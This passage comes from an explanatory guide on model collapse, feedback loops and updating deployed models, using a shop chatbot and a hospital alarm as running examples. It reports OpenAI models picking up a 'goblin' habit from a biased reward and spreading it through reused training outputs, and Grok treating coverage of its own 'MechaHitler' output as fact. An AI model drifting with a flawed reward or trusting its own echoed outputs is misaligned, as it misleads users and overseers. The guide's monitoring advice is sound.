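Suppose three suppliers' models train only on each other's text, and the shop trains its chatbot partly on human transcripts and partly on text from one of the three. The suppliers' models collapse, and so does the chatbot, even if most of its data is human. But a model trained entirely on generated text can avoid collapse if all of that text comes from models with a stable source. The shop therefore needs to ask where its suppliers' training data came from, as well as its own. The proof assumes that models train only on each round's new data and that every source keeps supplying at least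 a fixed share of that data, so it does not contradict the more encouraging results for accumulated data.

Variety among the models may help counter a gradual narrowing of the ideas they produce. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) studies this remedy.

### Filtering generated data

Developers usually filter generated text before training on it, with people or another model rejecting poor examples. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, found that filtering can at first bring a model's estimates closer to the true values, because the filter adds information the model did not have. In one experiment, an image generator started with 500 pictures of handwritten digits and retrained 40 times on its own filtered outputs. Its digits ended up looking similar to those of a generator trained on all 60,000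 real pictures. Without the filter, the digits degraded badly.

In the long run, though, the model converges to whatever the filter treats as correct. If the filter is biased, the early gains stop and may reverse. A stricter filter changes how fast the model converges but not the end point. If the shop's grader still applies the old 30-day refund period, repeated training on replies it approves will lead the chatbot to quote 30 days again.

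Correct training answers alone don't guarantee that a model's skills improve evenly either. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write their own training questions while a stronger model checked the answers. They define collapse as a fall in performance on held-out tests. One model trained this way improved at skills where it was already strong, such as answering questions about money, but got worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. An average score could hide these declines, as it hid the loss on the surgical wards.

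Their remedy is to use the model's mistakes to estimate which skills are weak, generate questions about those skills, and keep the ones to which the model gives several plausible answers. On four reasoning benchmarks, this raised one small model's average from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% for training on human data. The gain is modest, but it shows that generated data can help when a team chooses it to fill gaps in the model's skills.

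### The goblins in OpenAI's models

A feedback loop can also amplify a habit that happens to be rewarded. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 2026) traces one such habit through several generations of the company's models.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked it for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

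The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy conversations as in the rest.

The instructions explained only part of this, so OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Training had been unintentionally teaching the model to mention goblins.

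The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit also appeared without them. Over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. OpenAI describes how such a habit can then feed itself:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the favoured outputs contain a particular word.
3. The model uses the word more often in its training outputs.
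4. Developers reuse some of those outputs as examples for the model to imitate.
5. The model uses the word even more.

A search of GPT-5.5's example data found many entries with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. When staff noticed this in Codex, the company's coding agent, they added an instruction to suppress it.

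OpenAI found by measurement that mentions had risen, that they were concentrated in one personality, that the reward was biased, and that the words appeared in later training data. It inferred, mainly because the two rates rose together, that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to other conversations. The inference is persuasive, but something else in the same training could have raised both rates.

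The last link is less certain, because finding creature words in GPT-5.5's training data does not show how much those examples contributed to its behaviour. The biased reward may also have affected it. Training two copies of a model, one with the creature examples and one without, would separate the causes, but OpenAI does not report doing this. The evidence for a loop is still better than in most cases, because the company could inspect the rewards, the training data and the production outputs.

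As with the Claude Code faults, people noticed the problem before any evaluation detected it. A similar loop could spread something more harmful than goblins, such as a false claim that sounds confident. User ratings can also feed a system's habits back into training, as the thumbs-up data did in the GPT-4o case.

### Loops through search results

A system that searches the web can encounter its own past outputs without retraining. In July 2025, users asked Grok 4, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web. According to the xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the search found a viral meme about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler". Grok then treated coverage of its own earlier output as evidence about its identity.

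xAI changed Grok's instructions, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) also reported. For questions about Grok itself, the new instructions said that outside sources "on the web and X cannot be trusted" and told it to avoid searching. The company later added that this applied even when a user asked for a search. This is a sensible fix for questions about identity, where the developer knows the answer better than the web does. It does nothing about other subjects on which Grok's outputs have entered the search results. The explanation of the cause is also xAI's own.

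Experiments suggest the problem is more general. In the simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), language models' responses collapsed when the models retrieved articles they had written themselves. The models tested included GPT-5.2 Chat, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper leaves to future work the case where one model retrieves another's articles, which is closer to conditions on the web.

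*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a collapse in two stages. First, well-written AI-generated pages dominate the search results, so answers draw on fewer independent sources. Then low-quality or deliberately misleading pages get in as well. In the paper's experiments with misleading pages, a standard keyword-based ranking method let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers based on language models suppressed more of it. Better ranking therefore helps with the second stage, but a ranker that ranks pages by quality may well place polished generated pages higher, which would make the first stage worse.

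The shop could create such a loop by publishing some of its chatbot's replies as help pages that the policy search can find. Whether an error spreads depends on how many new wrong pages each wrong page produces:

new wrong pages = conversations that retrieve the page × share that repeat the error × share of replies published

If 100 conversations retrieve each wrong page, 60% of them repeat the error and the shop publishes 1% of replies, each wrong page leads to 0.6 new ones on average. The error then dies out after about 2.5 wrong pages in total, including the first. If the shop publishes 2% of replies instead, each wrong page leads to 1.2 new ones, and the number keeps growing until someone intervenes.

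### Loops through an agent's memory

Some agents save records of past tasks, or lessons drawn from them, and consult these later. An error in one task can then affect later tasks, unlike the errors described under "Measuring how errors spread through a system", which stay within one task.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested error propagation with AgentDriver, an agent that plans a car's path. The agent retrieved its earlier plans as examples, so mistakes in them could affect new plans, which it then stored. For comparison, the researchers replaced the stored plans with correct ones. Every method of choosing which plans to store performed worse than the same method with correct plans, and the gap appeared immediately.

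A single bad lesson can make an agent fail repeatedly on related tasks. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a user's software projects with more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity. The correct answer was that there were none. The program that wrote the lessons had access to this answer, and it stored the advice to reply "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and replied "N/A", although suitable projects existed. It failed each task in all eight attempts.

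A later version instead stored the procedure of opening the list of the user's projects, sorting it by stars and checking the numbers. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the three tasks. The developers had both hidden the correct answer from the lesson writer and excluded lucky successes. The comparison shows that a correct outcome is not enough reason to save a lesson, but it doesn't show which change helped.

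*Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites related work in which grading errors created false memories, and agents that scored their own work gave high scores to wrong episodes and reused them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes a stored error that affects later behaviour from one that is also written into a new lesson. In the second case, deleting the original record is not enough, because its copies remain.

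### Checking for these loops

To find a loop, a team has to know where its data came from. The shop should label every piece of text, when it is created, as coming from a customer, a member of staff, a particular version of the chatbot, or staff editing a chatbot's draft. The label has to stay with the text when someone copies it into a training set, a help page or an agent's memory. Even supposedly human data need checking. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that annotations researchers collected from crowdworkers have included generated text.

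A team can statistically estimate contamination in text of unknown origin. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) compares a whole collection with a sample of similar text written before generative AI became common. It measures vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much several small language models disagree about the text's predictability. Generated text tends to score lower on all three.

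Human text can also be repetitive, especially legal documents, clinical notes and computer code, so the method needs a separate threshold for each field. A simple threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended before the researchers corrected it. In their small training experiment, contamination caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and removing too much text carried its own risks. A high score therefore justifies investigating a collection but does not justify deleting it.

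Another check is to track the same measurements across model generations. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, suggest watching for less varied word choice, fewer distinct word sequences and early losses on rare cases. The team should compare each version with a fixed early version as well as its predecessor, because a habit that grows by 20% per generation may never look alarming but is about 2.5 times as common after five. The team should also split results by setting, since the goblins were concentrated in one personality.

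Counting words needs no human labels, so large samples are easy to collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 replies to 2 in 1,000, the shop would need about 23,500 replies from each version. Counting only detects habits that someone has thought to count, so the shop should also compare all word frequencies between versions and have people read replies containing the words whose use grew fastest.

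Finally, the team needs a test set of real data that no model has written, edited, selected or labelled, and that never enters training. In the bell-curve example, if the team tests each model against the previous round's data, the model's expected variance will be 99% of the test data's variance every time. This is true even after 100 rounds, when only 37% of the original variance remains. Comparing the model with the original data would reveal the loss.

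The shop could build its test set from real customer questions and have staff write and check the answers without a language model's help. It should include extra examples of rare questions, because collapse affects those first. If it wants an overall score, it should weight the results by how often each kind of question occurs. Old questions are less likely to contain generated text, but their answers may be out of date, so the shop can keep one fixed set to compare model generations and collect a new set each year to test answers about current policies.

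The shop can test whether the system's own outputs make its answers less accurate by running the same questions with and without the chatbot's own pages in the search index, or with the agent's memory switched on and off.

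## Responding to a gap or a loop

A team that has found a gap can respond in eight main ways. The table lists them roughly in order, starting with the quickest and easiest to reverse.

| Response | When it fits | How it can make matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | The system may be unreliable and nobody knows why yet | Staff start ignoring correct outputs too |
| Restrict use | One group, topic or site accounts for the loss | People outside the limit lose a system that may still have helped them |
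| Change the threshold | The model ranks cases well but raises too many or too few alarms | Fewer false alarms mean more missed patients, and vice versa |
| Roll back | The loss began with a new version | Old faults return, and newer components may not work with the old version |
| Recalibrate | The ranking is right but the predicted risks are wrong | The new risks may reflect the effect of treatment |
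| Repair the data supply | Inputs are missing, late or measured differently | A model that has since learned from the faulty inputs gets worse |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and correct answers has changed | The model learns from its own effects, or gets worse at rare cases |
| Withdraw | The harm exceeds the benefit and nothing quicker helps | Users lose the benefit, and staff may have no other routine to return to |

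Switching a system off takes minutes, but it should be the last response the team tries, because staff who have stopped using a system may be slow to trust it again. But if people are in serious danger, the team should switch the system off first and look for the cause afterwards.

### Responses that take hours or days

A warning should tell staff what to do. "Check surgical patients more often, because the model is missing more of them" is more useful than a notice that scores may be inaccurate. If a vague notice led nurses to ignore half of the hospital's alarms, the wards would have 10 more deteriorations per 1,000 patients. Davis and colleagues describe a surgical risk calculator that displays a banner about recent updates, along with the changes users should expect in its predictions and a request to report concerns. They add that a banner may be too brief to explain the return of a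 model the hospital had paused.

Restricting a system's use works when its performance drops because of cases outside its original population. Davis and colleagues describe a model at Vanderbilt that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 this figure jumped to 136 because the hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader group. Among the original patients it was 22. Limiting the model to those patients again would have undone most of the change without retraining, although Davis and colleagues think the broader use might still be worthwhile.

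Changing the threshold always involves a trade-off. Suppose the hospital raises its threshold, so that sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% and specificity rises from 90% to 95%. Alarms drop from 135 to about 83 per 1,000 patients, and precision rises from 30% to 42%, but the model misses 15 patients instead of 10. The change is only worthwhile if nurses respond better to the remaining alarms. To prevent as many deteriorations as before, they would have to prevent 57% of those the model flags, instead of 50%.

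Rolling back is the natural response when a loss begins on the day of a release. It requires a complete copy of the old version, including its prompt and settings. It doesn't help when the loss comes from a change in the world, since an older version of the chatbot would also quote the withdrawn 30-day refund period.

If errors have already spread, the team also has to correct their effects. The shop should first set a limit in the payment tool and then repair the policy search. After that, it can use its logs to correct the accounts and mark the affected conversations to keep them out of training data or an agent's memory.

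### Recalibration and repair

Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without changing the order of the patients. A common method is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

where the log-odds of a risk p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the team estimates a and b from recent outcomes. If b is 0.71, the calibration slope of Kopanitsa's deterioration model, and a is 0, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 83%, and one of 2% becomes 6%.

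Recalibration needs much less data than retraining because it estimates only two numbers. Guan and colleagues describe a comparison of five update strategies for a clinical model, in which simple recalibration often did as well as more complex methods. Another study they cite found that recalibration was enough in most cases and that only major shifts required full retraining. Recalibration can't help when the ranking is wrong, for example because a new treatment has made one warning sign harmless and left the others as dangerous as before.

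Recalibration is also vulnerable to feedback loops. Like retraining, it would lower the predicted risks of patients whom nurses had treated successfully, which could switch off the alarms for those patients.

Repairing the data supply is usually the best response to a broken input, but the team should check what data the current model was trained on. Suppose the hospital's laboratory feed failed in March and the developers retrained the model in June, while the feed was still down. The new model learned to predict without laboratory results, so restoring the feed could make its predictions worse until the developers retrain it on correct data.

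A hospital that buys its model may not have all of these options. Davis and colleagues note that licences can forbid local recalibration and retraining, and that poor documentation can also limit what a hospital can do. A hospital should therefore negotiate the right to recalibrate before it buys a model. It can also switch a model off, as the University of Michigan Hospital did with a sepsis alert in April 2020, after a shift in its patients set off spurious alarms, according to Guan and colleagues.

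### When to retrain

Published updates of clinical models are rare. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 37 articles from 2010 to the start of 2024, which described 56 models in clinical use:

| Updating after implementation | Models |
|---|---|
| No update reported | 49 |
| Recalibrated | 4 |
| Updated by deletion | 2 |
| Updated by an unreported method | 1 |

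The seven updated models (13%) came from only four articles, and only one model had a reported time from development to update, two years. Hospitals may have updated other models without publishing it, so the true share could be higher. Even so, developers have little published experience to guide them on when or how to update a model. Saelmans and colleagues recommend that developers always set out a strategy for both.

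A fixed schedule suits slow drift. The team knows when it will need labels and can warn users in advance. The owners of the surgical risk calculator update its models twice a year. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland. The models in that study, which predicted death in hospital, stayed effective for more than a year before a gradual decline made retraining necessary.

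A trigger suits sudden changes, such as a pandemic or a new treatment protocol, when the next scheduled update may come too late. The trigger should be a loss of performance large enough to matter. A trigger based on input statistics would have made the shop retrain its chatbot over a harmless rise in delivery questions before Christmas.

Most teams would probably do best with a scheduled review, at which they may decide to change nothing, plus a trigger for urgent cases. The trigger should start an investigation rather than automatic retraining, because a fall in measured sensitivity may only mean that the alarms are working.

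Retraining has other risks. Davis and colleagues warn that a model trained afresh on recent cases discards what the old model learned, can overfit, and may do no better than a recalibrated one. These risks are greater in small hospitals, which have fewer cases. Guan and colleagues describe a study of feedback loops in which repeated updates could increase false alarms even while AUROC looked stable. In that study, retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. But that history may contain outdated answers, so the shop would have to remove or relabel its old refund conversations.

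Before releasing a retrained model, the team should compare it with a recalibrated version of the old one on the same recent cases. The team should also check the retrained model for new errors that could affect other systems.

### What a holdout group costs

A team should check for feedback loops before retraining, since the records may contain the effects of the system's own outputs. It can get data without those effects from a holdout group, a random group of people for whom nobody sees or acts on the system's predictions.

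Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how large the group should be. Let N be the total number of people, including the n in the holdout group. The total cost is

cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a person without the system and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose care uses a model trained on the n holdout cases. A larger group means that more people go without the system, but the next model is more accurate for everyone else.

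They applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was 10,271, or 2.6%, with a 90% interval of 8,103 to 12,438. A more flexible method gave 13,313 and almost the same number of expected cases (8,164 against 8,172), so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They had to simulate the score's training data, so these figures are an illustration rather than a recommendation for hospitals.

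For the hospital, the cost is the number of patients who deteriorate. Without alarms, 5% of them do, so k₁ is 0.05. With alarms from a very well-trained model, 3% do. Suppose that a model trained on n patients has

k₂(n) = 0.03 + 5 / n

so that training on only 1,000 patients loses a quarter of the benefit. If the hospital retrains every two years and admits 24,000 patients in that time, the cost is lowest at approximately

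n = √(5 × 24,000 / 0.02) ≈ 2,450

The table shows the extra deteriorations over two years, compared with giving everyone alarms from a perfectly trained model:

| Patients held out | Extra deteriorations in the group | Extra deteriorations from a less accurate model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 235 | 245 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 115 | 135 |
| 2,450 | 49 | 44 | 93 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 19 | 119 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 7 | 207 |

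A group that is 2,000 patients too small is far worse than one that is 2,000 too large, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side. The figure of 5 is invented, but a real hospital could estimate it by training models on different-sized samples of its old data and measuring how quickly they improve as the samples grow. If the figure were 20, the best group would be twice as large.

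Even the best group leads to 93 deteriorations, or about 4 per 1,000 patients. If the old model's decline leads to fewer than that, the hospital should keep using it. But if retraining on treated patients eliminated all the useful alarms, it would lead to 20 deteriorations per 1,000 patients, or 480 over two years.

The hospital could keep a tenth of its patients in the holdout group at all times. This would provide about 2,400 cases in two years and let the hospital check continuously whether the alarms still help, but it would lead to two avoidable deteriorations a month. Alternatively, the hospital could turn the alarms off for a random half of patients during the five months before retraining. This would provide about the same number of cases, all of them recent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also place the holdout group shortly before the update.

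Nurses can spoil the comparison if they learn which readings set off an alarm and apply that knowledge to holdout patients, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having separate staff care for the two groups where that is ethical. They also warn against using patients who had a score but received no treatment as a substitute for a holdout group, because staff had reasons for not treating those patients, and those reasons may not be in the records.

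Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout group can itself be unethical, because everyone then depends on a worse model. This is persuasive for minor conditions but less so for a ward alarm known to prevent serious harm, because the patients in the group take the risk and later patients get the benefit. The hospital should therefore use a holdout group at release. Once it knows that the alarms help, it should turn them on for everyone and form another group only if an update seems to justify the risk to the patients in it.

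### Other safeguards for training data

Making some decisions at random can reveal outcomes that would otherwise go unobserved. Suppose a lender rejects 1,000 applicants a month because its model estimates their risk of default at 30%. If it lends to a random 5% of them anyway, and 5 of these 50 borrowers default, the 95% interval for the group's risk is about 3% to 22%. This interval excludes 30%, so one month's loans give the lender good evidence that the model's estimate is too high.

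The lender should record the probability of each decision at the time. In retraining, each of the 50 borrowers counts 1 / 0.05 = 20 times, so that together they represent the whole rejected group. If the lender later raises the share to 10%, each new case counts 10 times. Without recorded probabilities, the lender couldn't combine data from the two periods correctly. The method has the same limit as the correction for police patrols, since it provides no information about people who had no chance of a loan. Very small probabilities also make the results unstable, because a few borrowers represent many applicants.

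For a generative system, the equivalent safeguard is a fixed share of real data in each training round. Turgeman and Tirer found a slowdown when more than 50% of the data was generated, so the shop could require that at least half of each new batch be replies that staff wrote without the chatbot's help. Those replies should come from a random sample of conversations, not just the ones the chatbot hands over.

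### Legal duties in the European Union

Paragraph 4 of the EU AI Act's *Article 15*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to a rule on error propagation.

The same paragraph covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". The article does not prescribe a holdout group or any other method. It also leaves unclear whether a model that is retrained yearly but fixed in between counts as continuing to learn. A developer would be wise to assume that it does, because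 the feedback loop works the same way.

According to SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024), the provider, usually the developer, must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. This monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Some of the data may come from the organisations that use the system, so a developer should agree with a hospital on access to outcome data before selling it a model.

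The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed several dates:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 15, for uses listed in Annex III, such as some decisions about public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission guidance and template for the monitoring plan | Due by 2 September 2027 |

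Article 72 is not in the postponed sections. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect until they apply.

Systems in use before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A team planning a major retraining should therefore ask whether it would bring an older system under the Act.

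The hospital's model would probably fall under the August 2028 date if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, but a separate bill, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), could change this. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, quotes a clause that would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The July amendment left them in Section A, so developers should follow the bill's progress. The shop's chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk.

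### Pre-authorised changes and voluntary guidance

In the United States, a 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. Such a plan is optional, and changes outside it may need new authorisation. For the hospital's model, a plan might allow yearly recalibration on holdout data as long as sensitivity stays above 75%, but not allow the model to be used on children.

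The FDA's guidance on these plans, finalised in December 2024, recommends that they include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. This guidance is not binding, and NIST's advice to consider error propagation and feedback loops is also voluntary. The EU's template for monitoring plans will be guidance too, although the plan itself is mandatory.

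### A completed record

A short record of each review lets the next team see what earlier teams knew and why they acted. The example below covers the hospital model's first year, when the hospital turned the alarms off for a random tenth of patients. The limit for an early review is based on patients without an alarm, because the nurses' responses should not affect these patients' outcomes. In a normal quarter, about 2,600 patients have no alarm and 30 of them deteriorate, so the limit is 46, which is three standard deviations above 30.

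| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Ward warning model, version 1, threshold unchanged since release |
| Period | 1 November 2025 to 31 October 2026, 12,000 patients |
| Forecast | Sensitivity 80%, precision 30% |
| Observed with alarms on | Sensitivity 67%, precision 15% (10,800 patients) |
| Observed with alarms off | Sensitivity 80%, precision 30% (1,200 patients) |
| Uncertainty (95% intervals) | Alarms on: sensitivity 62–72%, precision 13–17%. Alarms off: sensitivity 70–90%, precision 23–37% |
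| Cause | Nurses respond to alarms and prevent deteriorations. 3% of patients deteriorated with alarms on and 5% with alarms off, a difference of 2 points (interval 0.7 to 3.3) |
| Other causes checked | Missing laboratory results at the same level as in the silent trial. Definition of deterioration unchanged. No clear loss on any one ward |
| Loop checks | Self-defeating loop present in the outcome records. No retraining since release, so the model has not learned from it |
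| Error propagation check | Staffing software uses the risk scores. Its threshold still matches the current model |
| Decision | Keep the model and threshold. Turn alarms on for all patients. Do not recalibrate or retrain on outcomes that the alarms influenced |
| Owner | Deputy medical director |
| Next review | 1 June 2027, or at once if more than 46 patients without an alarm deteriorate in a quarter |
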